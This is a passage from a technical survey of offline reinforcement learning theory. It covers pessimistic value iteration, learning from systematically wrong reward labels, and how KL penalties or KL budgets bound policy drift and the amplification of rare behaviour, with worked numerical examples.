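Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a penalty from every state-action pair separately, as if every estimate could be at its worst at the same time. This can be much too cautious. Suppose a path has 100 steps, and each reward has an independent estimate with normally distributed error and a standard error of 0.1. Using separate intervals that all hold at once with 95% probability lowers the estimated total reward by about 35. Using a joint region that limits the sum of squared errors, and contains the true rewards with the same probability, lowers it by only about 11.

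*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applies pessimism to whole value functions. For each candidate policy, the method forms a version space, which is the set of all functions in a chosen class that roughly satisfy the policy's Bellman equation on the data. It scores the policy by the lowest value that any function in this set predicts at the starting state, and returns the policy with the highest score. If the version spaces contain the true value functions, the regret against a comparison policy is at most the gap between the highest and lowest predictions for that policy.

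The coverage requirement is also weaker. Xie, Cheng and colleagues measure coverage by the largest possible ratio of a function's Bellman error under the comparison policy to its Bellman error under the data. This ratio never exceeds the maximum density ratio, and it can be much smaller when the function class generalises well between states. In linear tasks with few actions, their method needs fewer samples than Jin and colleagues' method, by a factor of about the number of features.

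In return, the method assumes that the function class contains a good approximation to every candidate policy's value function, and that applying a Bellman backup to any function in the class gives something close to another function in it. Searching over all policies and version spaces is computationally impractical, so the paper adds a workable approximation with a somewhat weaker guarantee.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reduce pessimism in another way in *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses a lower bound for only the reward function, rather than the value function or the transitions. It also draws on unlabelled data, which are usually much more plentiful than labelled data.

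### Labels that are consistently wrong

These guarantees all concern the reward recorded in the data. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards come from the task itself, and Li, Shi and colleagues assume that the learner knows the reward function and estimates only the transitions. If the rewards come from a proxy, the theorems bound regret on the proxy.

Suppose one of the other arms in the bandit has a true mean of 0.3, but its labels average 0.7 because the raters make the same mistake every time. With 10 trials, the arm's lower bound is 0.06, and the pessimistic learner doesn't pick it. At 154 trials, its lower bound overtakes that of the well-tested arm. With a million trials of both, the lower bounds are 0.698 and 0.598, so the learner picks the worse arm every time, and the additional data have raised its regret from 0 to 0.3.

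A wider margin only delays this, because any margin proportional to 1/√N shrinks towards zero as N grows. The margin also cannot reveal the fault. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) shows that the uncertainty term in pessimistic value iteration for linear tasks depends on which states and actions the data contain, not on the reward labels.

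An offline learner can tolerate a limited amount of mislabelling. For linear tasks with d features, corruption adds about dζ/n to the regret of the algorithm in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023), where n is the size of the dataset and ζ is the total corruption in it. The paper's lower bound nearly matches this. If ζ grows no faster than √n, the corruption doesn't change the order of the regret. But if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, ζ grows in proportion to n, and the added regret doesn't shrink to zero however large the dataset gets.

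Where the errors fall matters as much as how many there are. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a learner that cannot generalise must estimate the reward of each state-action pair separately, so an adversary can concentrate the errors on one pair. In a task with 1,000 equally common pairs, corrupting 0.1% of the data can make every label for one pair wrong. A systematic fault in a proxy could be just as concentrated, since it affects the same kind of behaviour every time.

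### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimistic learners often behave well even when their rewards are wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) reports results from about 16,000 agents trained on robot-control datasets, using the true rewards and three kinds of wrong reward: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. One task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward without falling. Agents trained on wrong rewards often did much better than the policy that collected the data, and in some cases better than agents trained on the true reward.

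A small grid world shows how this can happen. The true reward is +1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings stop early when the agent touches lava, whereas an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration gives the lowest possible value to whatever comes after the end of a short recording, so it favors paths that were recorded for a long time, which in this dataset lead to the key. It solved the task with all three wrong rewards, while a policy that copied the recorded actions failed.

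The paper calls this tendency a survival instinct and proves that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the constrained problem of maximising the labelled reward while almost never leaving the states and actions in the data. The wrong labels do little harm if every policy that does well on this problem is also good by the true reward, a condition the paper calls positive data bias. The theorem replaces an assumption about the reward with one about the data, and it gives no protection against a bad policy that stays within the data and scores well on the wrong labels.

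The failures in the experiments fit this explanation. In the hopping task, recordings end when the robot falls, so longer recordings usually show better behaviour. In halfcheetah, a running task, every recording has 1,000 steps, so length does not indicate quality. Agents trained there on wrong rewards mostly did no better than a copy of the recorded behaviour. On one halfcheetah dataset that mixed mediocre and expert behaviour, results worsened as the labels differed more from the true reward. Wrong rewards also did worse than the true one on hopping and walking data from several different policies, where an agent could stay within the data in many ways.

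Two offline algorithms with provable pessimism generally did well where longer recordings showed better behaviour, but CQL, a popular algorithm that lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on the walking datasets. Before training hopping and walking agents on wrong rewards, the team removed the final transitions of recordings that ended in a fall. How recordings end in the dataset is therefore part of the experimental set-up.

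*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), a later study of offline learning from patients' preferences about their diabetes treatment, reports that replacing labels with their negatives caused significant deterioration only when all of them were wrong, and suggests pessimism as a possible reason. Part of the result has a simpler explanation, because if fewer than half the labels are reversed at random, their average still points in the right direction. Only the good results with more than half reversed clearly need another explanation.

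This creates a trade-off when choosing a dataset. Broader data can help a pessimistic learner find a better policy when the reward is right, but they also give it more ways to exploit the reward when it is wrong. In the traffic simulator described earlier, a pessimistic learner trained only on ordinary human driving would have been unlikely to learn to park cars on the on-ramps, because almost no recordings show this. Adding thousands of recordings from experimental controllers that sometimes parked there would have supplied the missing evidence, and the proxy would have rated the parking highly.

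Li, Misra and colleagues suggest measuring how much the data contribute to performance by training the same algorithm on zero, random and reversed rewards and scoring the resulting policies on the true reward. If all three do well, good performance with the intended reward is weak evidence that the reward is right. Developers can also shape the data directly. When the team removed every unsafe transition from a set of safety benchmarks and trained ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest, the agents performed about as well as specialised safe-learning methods and mostly avoided unsafe behaviour, except on one family of tasks that was also hard for the other methods.

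Removing unsafe transitions works only if the developer can recognise them, and even a few left in the data can matter. The paper notes that data from an expert who occasionally takes a very bad action may have no positive bias, even though imitation works well on them. An imitator repeats the bad action about as rarely as the expert did, but a pessimistic learner can choose it every time if the data contain enough examples of it and the reward overrates it.

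## Setting a KL penalty and bounding how far the policy can move

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, even when the proxy reward is wrong. Pessimism doesn't keep a policy close to the one that collected the data, and it doesn't correct consistently wrong labels.

### The regularised optimum

We assume proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1 and measure values as discounted totals without the factor 1 − γ, so values lie between 0 and H. The penalised value of a policy π is its discounted total proxy reward minus β times the discounted sum of its per-step KL divergences from π_ref. This is H times the objective given earlier, with the same β.

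Take a single state first. Let Q(a) be the value of choosing action a, including everything that follows, and define

V = β · log Σ_a π_ref(a) · exp(Q(a)/β)

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp( (Q(a) − V)/β )

V is the constant that makes the probabilities π*(a) sum to 1. Solving the second line for Q(a) and substituting it into the objective gives, for any policy π,

Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) − β · KL(π, π_ref) = V − β · KL(π, π*)

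A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the best policy and V is its penalised value. Over many steps, Q(s, a) is the immediate proxy reward plus γ times the average V of the next state. Solving these equations together gives the regularised optimum at every state.

V lies between the reference policy's average Q and the highest Q. Suppose the reference policy chooses an action worth 0 90% of the time and an action worth 1 10% of the time. The optimal policy chooses the better action 23% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 0.2. Since Q and V both lie between 0 and H, the optimal policy's probability for any action in any state is within a factor of e^(H/β) of the reference policy's.

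The horizon matters when choosing β because one action can affect the reward at every later step. In the two-state task described earlier, H is 100 and the reference spends 9% of its time in the second state, where the proxy wrongly gives a reward of 1 instead of 0. The regularised optimum spends 19% of its time there with β = 100, 40% with β = 40 and 85% with β = 10. A β of 10 would be a very strong penalty in a one-step problem with the same rewards.

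### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

Bayes' rule also multiplies a starting distribution by a factor and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference language model as the prior and exp(r̂/β) as the evidence. They imagine the event "this response is optimal" and shift the rewards so that exp(r̂/β) is a valid probability for it. The regularised optimum is the posterior given that event. Training with a KL penalty is then variational inference, the search for the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the posterior.

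The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty preserves variety. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring response, and Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect reward. A reward difference of 2.3β between two responses multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by ten, so with a small β, the proxy counts as strong evidence. But the update doesn't allow for the proxy being wrong, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

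The Bayesian reading needs a correction when actions have random consequences. Suppose β = 1, and a gamble leads to a state worth 10 with probability 1% and to a worthless state otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.1 on average, but an agent using exact Bayesian updating would value it at log(0.01·e^10 + 0.99), or about 5.4, because conditioning on success makes the lucky outcome look likely in hindsight. The agent would therefore prefer the gamble to a certain reward of 1. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), a tutorial by Sergey Levine, traces this to an assumption that the agent can influence its own luck, and warns of disastrous outcomes. Keeping the true transition probabilities fixed and searching only over policies corrects the problem and leads back to the regularised optimum.

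### Drift can't exceed the proxy gain divided by β

The simplest limit on drift follows from comparing the optimum with the reference. The reference pays no penalty, so its penalised value is just its proxy return, R_ref. The optimum's penalised value must be at least as high:

R* − β · (path KL) ≥ R_ref

Here R* is the optimum's proxy return, and the path KL is the discounted sum of the per-step divergences. Rearranging gives

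path KL ≤ (R* − R_ref)/β ≤ H/β

The last step holds because returns lie between 0 and H. The occupancy KL is never larger than the path KL, so the same limits apply to it. The proof assumes only that the policy's penalised value is no lower than the reference's, so it also covers imperfectly trained policies that meet this condition. A developer can check the condition by running both policies.

An identity makes the accounting exact for the optimum. Liu proves that any policy's shortfall in penalised value equals β times the KL divergence of its paths from the optimum's paths. Applying this to the reference policy gives

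R* − R_ref = β · [ KL(P*, P_ref) + KL(P_ref, P*) ]

where P* and P_ref are the two path distributions. For small moves the two divergences are nearly equal, so the path KL is about half the limit. In the two-state task with β = 100, the proxy return rises by 9.9. The limit is therefore 0.099 nats, and the actual path KL is 0.053. The worst-case figure H/β, available before any training, is 1 nat.

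A very strong penalty shrinks the achievable gain. The companion paper *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows that the optimal policy's penalised value exceeds the reference policy's by at most H³/(8β). A similar calculation limits the path KL to H³/(8β²), because Q varies by at most H within a state. This bound is tighter than H/β when β exceeds H²/8.

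The gain limit and Pinsker's inequality can sometimes guarantee together that the true return improves. In a one-step problem, if the proxy gain is G and the reward error has range B, the extra error is at most B·√(G/(2β)). With β = 1, a gain of 0.1 and an error range of 0.3, this bound is 0.067, so the true return rises by at least 0.033. With an error range of 0.5, the bound would be 0.11, which is larger than the gain, so an improvement would no longer be guaranteed.

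### How much more likely any one behaviour can become

A limit on KL alone gives little protection against rare behaviour. The exponential form of the optimum gives more protection, by an amount that depends on whether the environment is random.

With deterministic transitions and a fixed horizon of H undiscounted steps, Q is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The log of each action's probability ratio is therefore

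log( π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) = ( r̂(s, a) + V(next state) − V(s) )/β

Adding these along a path cancels every intermediate value, leaving the path's total proxy reward minus the value of the starting state, all divided by β. This is at most H/β, so no path, and therefore no set of paths, can become more than e^(H/β) times as likely as under the reference.

Text generation fits this case because each token is added to the text so far. For a language model that receives a single score between 0 and B for its response, B replaces H. With B = 10 and β = 1, the factor is about 22,000, so the probability of a response could rise from one in a million to 2.2%.

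The cancellation fails when transitions are random, because the policy chooses actions for their average consequences rather than for what happens on a particular path. An unlucky path can contain many actions that are more likely under the optimum than under the reference and still earn almost nothing, so its total reward no longer limits its probability ratio. Discounting alone has a similar effect, because it is equivalent to a run of random length. Liu gives the example of one state with two actions, one rewarded and one not, which the reference chooses equally often. Each rewarded action multiplies the ratio by the same factor above 1, so the ratio exceeds any limit after enough rewarded actions in a row. With β = H = 100, a run of 1,000 rewarded actions is about 147 times as likely under the optimum as under the reference, although e^(H/β) is only 2.7.

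The ratio can therefore be unbounded, but it can be large only for events that remain improbable under the optimum. Liu's theorem, from a single-author preprint of November 2026, makes this precise. For every event E on the path of a discounted run,

P_ref(E) ≥ e^(−2.75·H/β) · P*(E)^(1 + 6H/β)

The same inequality holds for the share of time that each policy spends in any set of state-action pairs. It requires no assumption about the number of states, the transitions or the reference policy. Solving for P*(E) gives the most probability that the optimum can give to an event that is rare under the reference:

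P*(E) ≤ ( e^(2.75·H/β) · P_ref(E) )^( 1/(1 + 6H/β) )

The next table applies this to an event with a reference probability of one in a million. Its last column uses only the H/β limit on the path KL and the exact two-outcome inequality.

| H/β | Deterministic, fixed horizon | Random transitions, Liu's theorem | Random transitions, KL limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 in a million | 2.2 in a million | 0.16% |
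| 0.1 | 1.1 in a million | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 in a million | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 in a million | 21% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 148 in a million | 99.8% | 41% |

For random transitions, Liu's theorem gives a much tighter limit than the simple KL limit when β is at least ten times the horizon H. When H/β exceeds about 0.5, the simple KL limit is tighter for events this rare, so a developer should compute both and use the smaller. The constants 6 and 2.75 are one of several possible pairs. Liu also proves the theorem with 5 and 4.43, which lowers the second row's figure from 0.021% to 0.013%.

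### Why the theorem holds

Let L be the ratio of a path's probability under the optimum to its probability under the reference. For any positive number α, Hölder's inequality gives

P*(E) ≤ ( E*[L^α] )^(1/(1+α)) · P_ref(E)^(α/(1+α))

where E* is the average over the optimum's paths. It is therefore enough to show that L^α has a small average for some α, and Liu uses α = β/(6H). The sum that cancelled in the deterministic case now leaves an extra term:

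β · log L = R + Ξ − V(s_0)

R is the total proxy reward along the path. Ξ measures bad luck by summing, over every step, the expected value of what comes next minus the value of what actually came next. The end of the run has a value of zero.

The reward is at most the number of steps, which has mean H, and the chance of a run lasting many times H falls exponentially. The luck term is harder to control because each step can contribute up to H. The value at stake never exceeds H, and Liu shows that the expected variance still to come is at most 2H² from any point on the path, whereas treating H steps separately would suggest a total variance of order H³. Khasminskii's lemma then uses Liu's result to bound the chance of extreme totals.

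Together, the two parts keep the logarithm of the average of L^α below 0.458. Rearranging Hölder's inequality multiplies this bound by 6H/β, which gives the constant 2.75 after rounding up. It also changes the exponent to 1 + 1/α, which equals 1 + 6H/β.

The result is useful over long horizons because it follows whole paths. Liu notes that an earlier bound by Hao and colleagues instead multiplies together the largest possible ratio at each step, so it grows as e^(H(H+1)/β), which is e^101 when β = H = 100.

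### What random transitions can do in small and large tasks

In a task with few states, a different argument limits the amplification without any power. If the policy can reach S states, no state-action pair's share of time grows by more than a factor of

e^( (2S − 1)·H/β )

In the proof, each state's occupancy is a ratio of sums whose terms are products of S − 1 transition probabilities. Changing the policy changes each of these probabilities by at most a factor of e^(H/β), and the choice of action adds one more such factor. For a state-action pair with an occupancy of one in a million and H/β = 0.1, the resulting bound is tighter than the power law in tasks with up to 27 reachable states, but it is too loose to be useful in tasks with thousands.

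Liu also constructs a family of tasks in which the amplification has no fixed limit. Each task is a chain of states with two actions, *go* and *quit*, which the reference chooses equally often. *Quit* ends in a worthless state. *Go* leads with probability one half to a state worth H, and otherwise to the next state in the chain. The optimum gives *go* a probability above one half at every state because it may lead to the state worth H. This raises the probability of continuing along the chain at every step, so a path that reaches the end becomes more likely even though it never reaches the reward.

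Suppose β = H, the horizon is very long, and the state at the end of the chain is worth about 0.42H. The optimum then chooses *go* with probability 0.67 at every state. On a ten-state chain, the reference reaches the end about once in a million runs and the optimum about 18 times. Each additional state multiplies the ratio by 1.34, so on a long enough chain it exceeds any fixed factor. Liu proves that when β is at least H, the reference's probability of reaching the end is at most the optimum's raised to the power 1 + κH/β, where κ is at least 0.045. Any bound relating the two probabilities in this range must therefore include some power.

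The proved limits are far higher than the drift in this example. At H/β = 1, the probability of a one-in-a-million event in the chain rises to 18 in a million, while the best limit in the table is 9.5%. Liu's calculations on 900 small random tasks also suggest that the theorem is loose, since the logarithm that the proof keeps below 0.458 never exceeded 8% of that bound. The 21% in the table is a poor prediction of what a typical penalised policy will do, but a developer who needs a guarantee for an unfamiliar environment can't assume that the environment is as benign as the chain.

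### The limits hold for a wrong reward

These proofs use only the range of the proxy and the fact that the policy maximises the proxy minus the penalty, or at least does no worse than the reference on that objective. They don't depend on the true reward, so the limits are the same for an accurate reward, a reward model fitted to too little data, and a formula that rewards the wrong thing entirely.

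The range must cover every possible response, including rare ones. If a learned reward model usually scores responses between 0 and 1 but gives a few strange ones a score of 50, the relevant factor is e^(50/β) rather than e^(1/β). Clipping the reward model's output to between 0 and 1 before training restores the smaller factor, even for responses nobody anticipated.

Liu's theorem and the deterministic limit also apply only to the exact optimum, which ordinary training doesn't reach. By the path identity, a policy whose penalised value is 0.1β below the optimum's can differ from the optimum by 0.1 nats of path KL. That is enough to raise a behaviour's probability from one in a million under the optimum to 1.2% under the trained policy. The gain limit is therefore safer to rely on unless a developer can show that the shortfall in penalised value is a very small fraction of β.

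### A penalty or a fixed KL budget

Instead of charging for drift, a developer can forbid more than a fixed amount of it: maximise the proxy return subject to an average KL of at most ε. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, do this in an algorithm for simulated robot control. They replace the penalty because reward and KL have no natural common scale, which makes the coefficient difficult to choose. Their solution has the same exponential form as before, and the algorithm finds the coefficient by minimising

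β · ε + (average over states of V)

where V is the soft value defined above, which itself depends on β. This function is convex, so a simple search finds the minimum.

A KL penalty and a KL budget also give the same set of policies in long tasks. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves that the action KL, averaged over the states the new policy visits, is a Bregman divergence between occupancy measures, meaning the gap between a convex function and its tangent. The averaged KL is therefore convex in the new policy's occupancy measure, while the return is linear in it. By convex duality, for every budget that the optimal policy uses in full, there is a penalty coefficient β that gives the same optimal policy.

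A KL penalty and a KL budget have different effects when the proxy reward changes. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient β by ten, but it leaves the optimal policy under a budget unchanged. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 100 to a kind of response that the reference policy produces one time in a million, and scores between 0 and 1 to everything else. With β = 1, the optimal policy produces that kind of response almost every time, whereas a budget of 0.1 nats limits it to 1.2% of responses.

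A KL budget does worse than a fixed penalty when the proxy contains little information. Suppose the reference policy chooses two actions equally often, and their proxy rewards differ by 0.01, perhaps through noise alone. With a fixed penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy chooses the higher-scoring action 50.25% of the time. With a budget of 0.1 nats, it does so 72% of the time, as it would with β at about 0.01, because using the whole budget always raises the proxy return a little.

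A budget on the average KL divergence also allows large changes in rare states. If 0.1% of the states the policy visits are of one kind, a budget of 0.1 nats permits a divergence of up to 100 nats in those states, provided the policy matches the reference everywhere else. A fixed β limits the change at every state, but under a budget that limit depends on the β the optimisation arrives at, so a developer using a budget should record it.

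The policy a budget is measured from matters just as much. Abdolmaleki and colleagues limit the KL from the current policy at each update, mainly to keep learning stable, so the reference moves with every update. For a policy that draws actions from a normal distribution with fixed variance, 100 updates of 0.001 nats in the same direction add up to 10 nats from the original policy, because KL grows with the square of the distance between the means. A limit on each update therefore does not replace a penalty or budget measured from a fixed reference.

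## Whether a KL penalty makes pessimism unnecessary

A KL penalty can replace pessimism as a protection against sampling error when β is large compared with the rewards, but a penalty that strong lets the policy improve only a little. When β is small, the plug-in estimator can fail much as it does without the penalty. Many recent theorems seem stronger than this because they bound regularised regret, which takes far less data to reduce than regret on the return.

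### Why regularised regret falls faster

By the identity in the previous section, a policy's regularised regret in a one-step problem is β times its KL divergence from the regularised optimum π*. Suppose the learner's reward estimate for each action a is off by Δ(a), and the learner returns the policy that would be optimal if its estimates were right. Its log-probabilities are then off by Δ(a)/β, apart from a constant. For small errors, the KL divergence is about half the variance of that difference, so

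regularised regret ≈ Var(Δ) / (2β)

where the variance is over the actions that π* chooses. Halving the error cuts the regularised regret to a quarter. Without a penalty, the learner can lose as much as the error itself.

Suppose the reference policy chooses two actions equally often, β is 1, and the estimated difference between their rewards has a standard error of 1/√n after n observations. An error of 0.09 in this difference adds at most about 0.001 to the regularised regret but can reduce the return by 0.09. The typical error falls to 0.09 after about 125 observations, but a plain regret of 0.001 requires an error of 0.001, which takes a million observations. In general, the data needed for a regret of ε grow as 1/ε on the regularised objective and as 1/ε² on the return.

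The approximation fails once the errors exceed β. The exponential form then puts nearly all the probability on the action with the highest estimate, and the loss is again proportional to the error. The 1/ε rate therefore applies only when the target ε is below about β.

### Covering one policy is enough with pessimism

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) starts from a version of this formula that also holds for large errors. (A contextual bandit is a one-step problem with many possible states, called contexts.) Regularised regret is at most 1/β times the average of Δ² under an intermediate policy, which is the regularised optimum for some blend of the estimated and true rewards. This policy puts extra probability on actions that the learner overrates, which may be those with the least data. *Sharp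 Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), the first paper to prove a 1/ε rate for these problems offline, avoided this difficulty by requiring data that cover every policy.

Pessimism allows a weaker requirement. If the learner subtracts a margin that makes every estimate too low, Δ is never positive. Moving from the true reward towards the estimate then shifts probability away from the actions with the largest errors. Zhao and colleagues prove that the average of Δ² is therefore never higher under the intermediate policy than under π*, so

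regularised regret ≤ (1/β) · (average of Δ² under π*)

The learner now needs good data only for the actions that π* chooses.

The amount of data follows from a short calculation. Suppose the reference policy collected n samples. The squared margin for an action is proportional to 1/(n · π_ref(a)), and its average under π* is the sum of π*(a)/(n · π_ref(a)). With K actions and a largest ratio of C*, this sum is at most KC*/n, which gives a regularised regret of about KC*/(βn). Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, add the case where β is small. Apart from constants and logarithms, the pessimistic learner needs

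n ≈ K · C* / ( ε · max(ε, β) )

With several contexts, K is the number of context-action pairs. Ji and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match this rate, so no other method can do much better in the worst case. With 100 actions, C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives one million samples for β = 0.1 and ten million for β ≤ 0.01.

The unregularised bandit rate given earlier has no factor K, partly because C* means something different here. Suppose a reference policy chooses 99 actions equally often, and 33 of them are tied for best. An unregularised comparison policy can choose the same one of the 33 every time, so C* is 99. As β goes to zero, the regularised optimum spreads its probability evenly over all 33, and C* approaches 3. Ji and colleagues base their small-β lower bound on bandits like this one, which have many best actions.

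### The cost of leaving pessimism out

When the reference policy collected the data, the KL penalty provides some coverage. With rewards between 0 and 1, no action can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference, so the data cover every policy the learner could return, including the intermediate one. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses plain estimates without pessimism and still gets a 1/ε rate. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, omitting pessimism weakens the guarantee by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

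Over several steps this factor compounds. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study tasks with exactly H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value. After each recorded transition, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Their version uses the soft value V from the previous section for the next state, where ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimate. With S states and A actions, it needs a number of transitions of order

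e^(H(H+1)/β) · H⁸ · S · A · C* / (β · ε)

A pessimistic version needs H⁷SAC*/(βε), without the exponential factor. At H = 10 and β = 10, that factor is e^11, or about 60,000.

The factor arises because errors pass backwards from each step to the one before. If the estimates can be too high, the error in a state's soft value depends partly on how often the *learned* policy chooses the overrated actions. To express this in terms of π*, whose actions the data cover, the proof multiplies the squared error by e^(2L/β), where L is the number of steps remaining. A similar factor appears when the proof compares the states the two policies visit. Multiplying over all H steps gives e^(H(H+1)/β).

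With pessimistic estimates, the error in the soft value lies between zero and the average error in the action values under π*. The upper limit holds because the soft value is a convex function of the action values, and its gradient at the true values is π*. The squared error is therefore not multiplied when it propagates back a step.

A developer could shrink the exponential factor by raising β, but this also limits how much the policy can improve. The next table shows both effects for H = 10. Its last column bounds the penalised value that any policy can gain over the reference, on a scale where the total reward is at most 10. The bound holds because the soft value exceeds the reference policy's average by at most L²/(8β) at each step.

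| β | Extra factor without pessimism | Largest possible penalised gain over the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 billion | 9.6 |
| 10 | 60,000 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 39 | 1.6 |
| 110 | 2.7 | 0.44 |

Hao and colleagues warn about the same trade-off. If the penalty is strong enough, the reference policy may already reach the desired accuracy without any data. Their exponential factor is part of an upper bound, and they do not prove that Q-learning without pessimism needs that much data.

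Some games avoid the exponential factor. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) studies two-player zero-sum games in which each player's objective includes a KL penalty. In language-model training, the players can be two policies that answer the same prompt, and the payoff is how often people prefer one answer to the other. The learner fits the payoffs by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game, with no margin for uncertainty. The equilibrium's error, measured by how much the players could gain by switching strategies, shrinks as 1/n, whereas earlier pessimistic methods for these games guaranteed only 1/√n. The dependence on β is mild, at 1/β + 1/β³.

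The proof relies on the players having opposed payoffs, so an error that makes a pair of actions look better for one player makes it look equally worse for the other. When both learned strategies differ from the equilibrium, the effects of errors on pairs of deviations cancel exactly. Only the errors in cases where one player deviates and the other plays the equilibrium strategy remain. A single learner has no opponent, so its errors don't cancel in this way.

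The data must still cover every possible deviation by one player against the other's equilibrium strategy, which is much more than covering one good policy. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that learning such games offline requires this coverage, so even pessimism could not have reduced the requirement to one policy.

### Unknown transitions and a failure of the plug-in estimator

Liu gives sharper rates for discounted tasks whose random transitions the learner must estimate. His pessimistic learner subtracts a margin from each estimated backup, as pessimistic value iteration does, but uses the soft value. Let Z be the total amount by which its estimates fall short along a path. Then

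regularised regret ≤ 2 · (average over π*'s paths of the smaller of Z²/β and Z)

As in the bandit rate, the multi-step loss is quadratic in the shortfall when Z is below β and linear when Z is above β.

The dependence on the horizon comes from the size of Z. With a Hoeffding margin, each step adds a shortfall proportional to H/√n. A path of about H steps adds up to H²/√n, and squaring this gives H⁴/n. The variance-based margin described earlier reduces H⁴ to H³, because the variances along a path add up to only about H². The learner then needs about

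K · C* · H³ / (β · ε)

transitions, where K is the number of state-action pairs. Liu proves this for β of at least 1.4H. For smaller β he proves a rate with H⁴, which improves to H³ once the data contain enough records of every relevant pair. His lower bound, KC*H³/(ε · max(ε, β)), extends the bandit rate by a factor of H³.

These rates assume a given C*. When the reference policy collected the data, Liu can drop this assumption by using the power-law coverage theorem from the previous section. For β ≥ 1.4H, the number of transitions needed grows as (1/ε)^(1 + 6H/β), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 at β = 6H and 5.3 at β = 1.4H, so data from the reference policy are enough in principle, but the amount needed may be impractical.

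Liu's companion paper shows that the plug-in estimator matches the best possible rate when the learner can sample every state-action pair equally often from a simulator. Data from a reference policy are less even, and Liu constructs a task in which this matters. The task has a single decision. A good outcome leads to a state with reward 1 at every later step, and a bad one leads to a state with no reward. Half the time, the reference policy chooses a main action, which has a good outcome with probability 3/4. The other half of the time, it chooses among many rare actions, each of which has a good outcome with probability 1/2. There are about n/H of these, so the data contain each of them about once or not at all.

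Many rare actions succeed in their only trial, and the plug-in estimator treats their success as certain. With H = 20 and β = 0.4, these lucky actions have an estimated value of 19, while the main action has a true value of 14.25. The difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lucky actions by e^(4.75/0.4), or about 140,000. Together they have about 9% of the reference policy's probability, so the plug-in policy almost always chooses one of them, although their true value is only 9.5. In Liu's simulations, the plug-in estimator's average regularised regret was at least 5.4 at every sample size tested, from 2,000 to 200,000.

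A pessimistic learner chooses the main action, as in the earlier bandit with one well-tested arm. In the same simulations, its average regularised regret was at most 0.05 with 20,000 or more samples, though it was 0.41 in at least one setting with 2,000. These runs used a simpler margin than the theorems do, but Liu also proves that his own pessimistic learner's loss tends to zero on this family. A summed version of C* stays below 6 throughout, so coverage is not the problem here.

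The number of rare actions in this family of tasks grows with the dataset, so no sample size is safe for all tasks with good coverage. The same problem arises for a language model with more possible responses than any dataset can contain. In any one task, the number of rare actions is fixed, so more data would eventually reveal their true values and the plug-in estimator would stop failing.

Liu proves the failure only for β below roughly H/(4 log(n/H)), and the proof never covers β above H/35. He leaves open whether pessimism is needed when β is large. In another of his simulations, with β = 8H and plenty of data along the optimum's path, the plug-in estimator lost less than both pessimistic learners. When the estimates are already good, a pessimistic learner gives up value to guard against errors that are not there.

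### A χ² penalty as a form of pessimism

One response to this kind of failure is to replace the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues do in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). As Liu notes, they argue that a KL penalty does not prevent over-optimisation when the data cover only one good policy.

The reason goes back to the change-of-measure inequalities. Let σ be the root-mean-square error of the reward estimates under the reference policy. If that policy collected the data, fitting the rewards by least squares makes σ small, at a rate of about 1/√n. For any policy in a one-step problem, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the average error by σ · √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the policy's divergence from the reference. A product is never more than half the sum of the squares of its factors, so for any β

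average error ≤ (β/2) · (1 + χ²) + σ²/(2β)

Suppose the learner maximises its estimated reward minus (β/2) · χ². The penalty then cancels the part of the error bound that grows as the policy moves away, just as a pessimistic margin would. Applying the bound to the learned policy and to a comparison policy with divergence χ_c² gives

regret ≤ β · (1 + χ_c²) + σ²/β

With the best choice of β, the right-hand side becomes 2σ · √(1 + χ_c²), which is at most 2σ√C*. This bounds regret on the return, with no penalty subtracted, and has the same √(C*/n) form as the pessimistic guarantee for bandits. The learner does not have to compute a confidence interval for each action.

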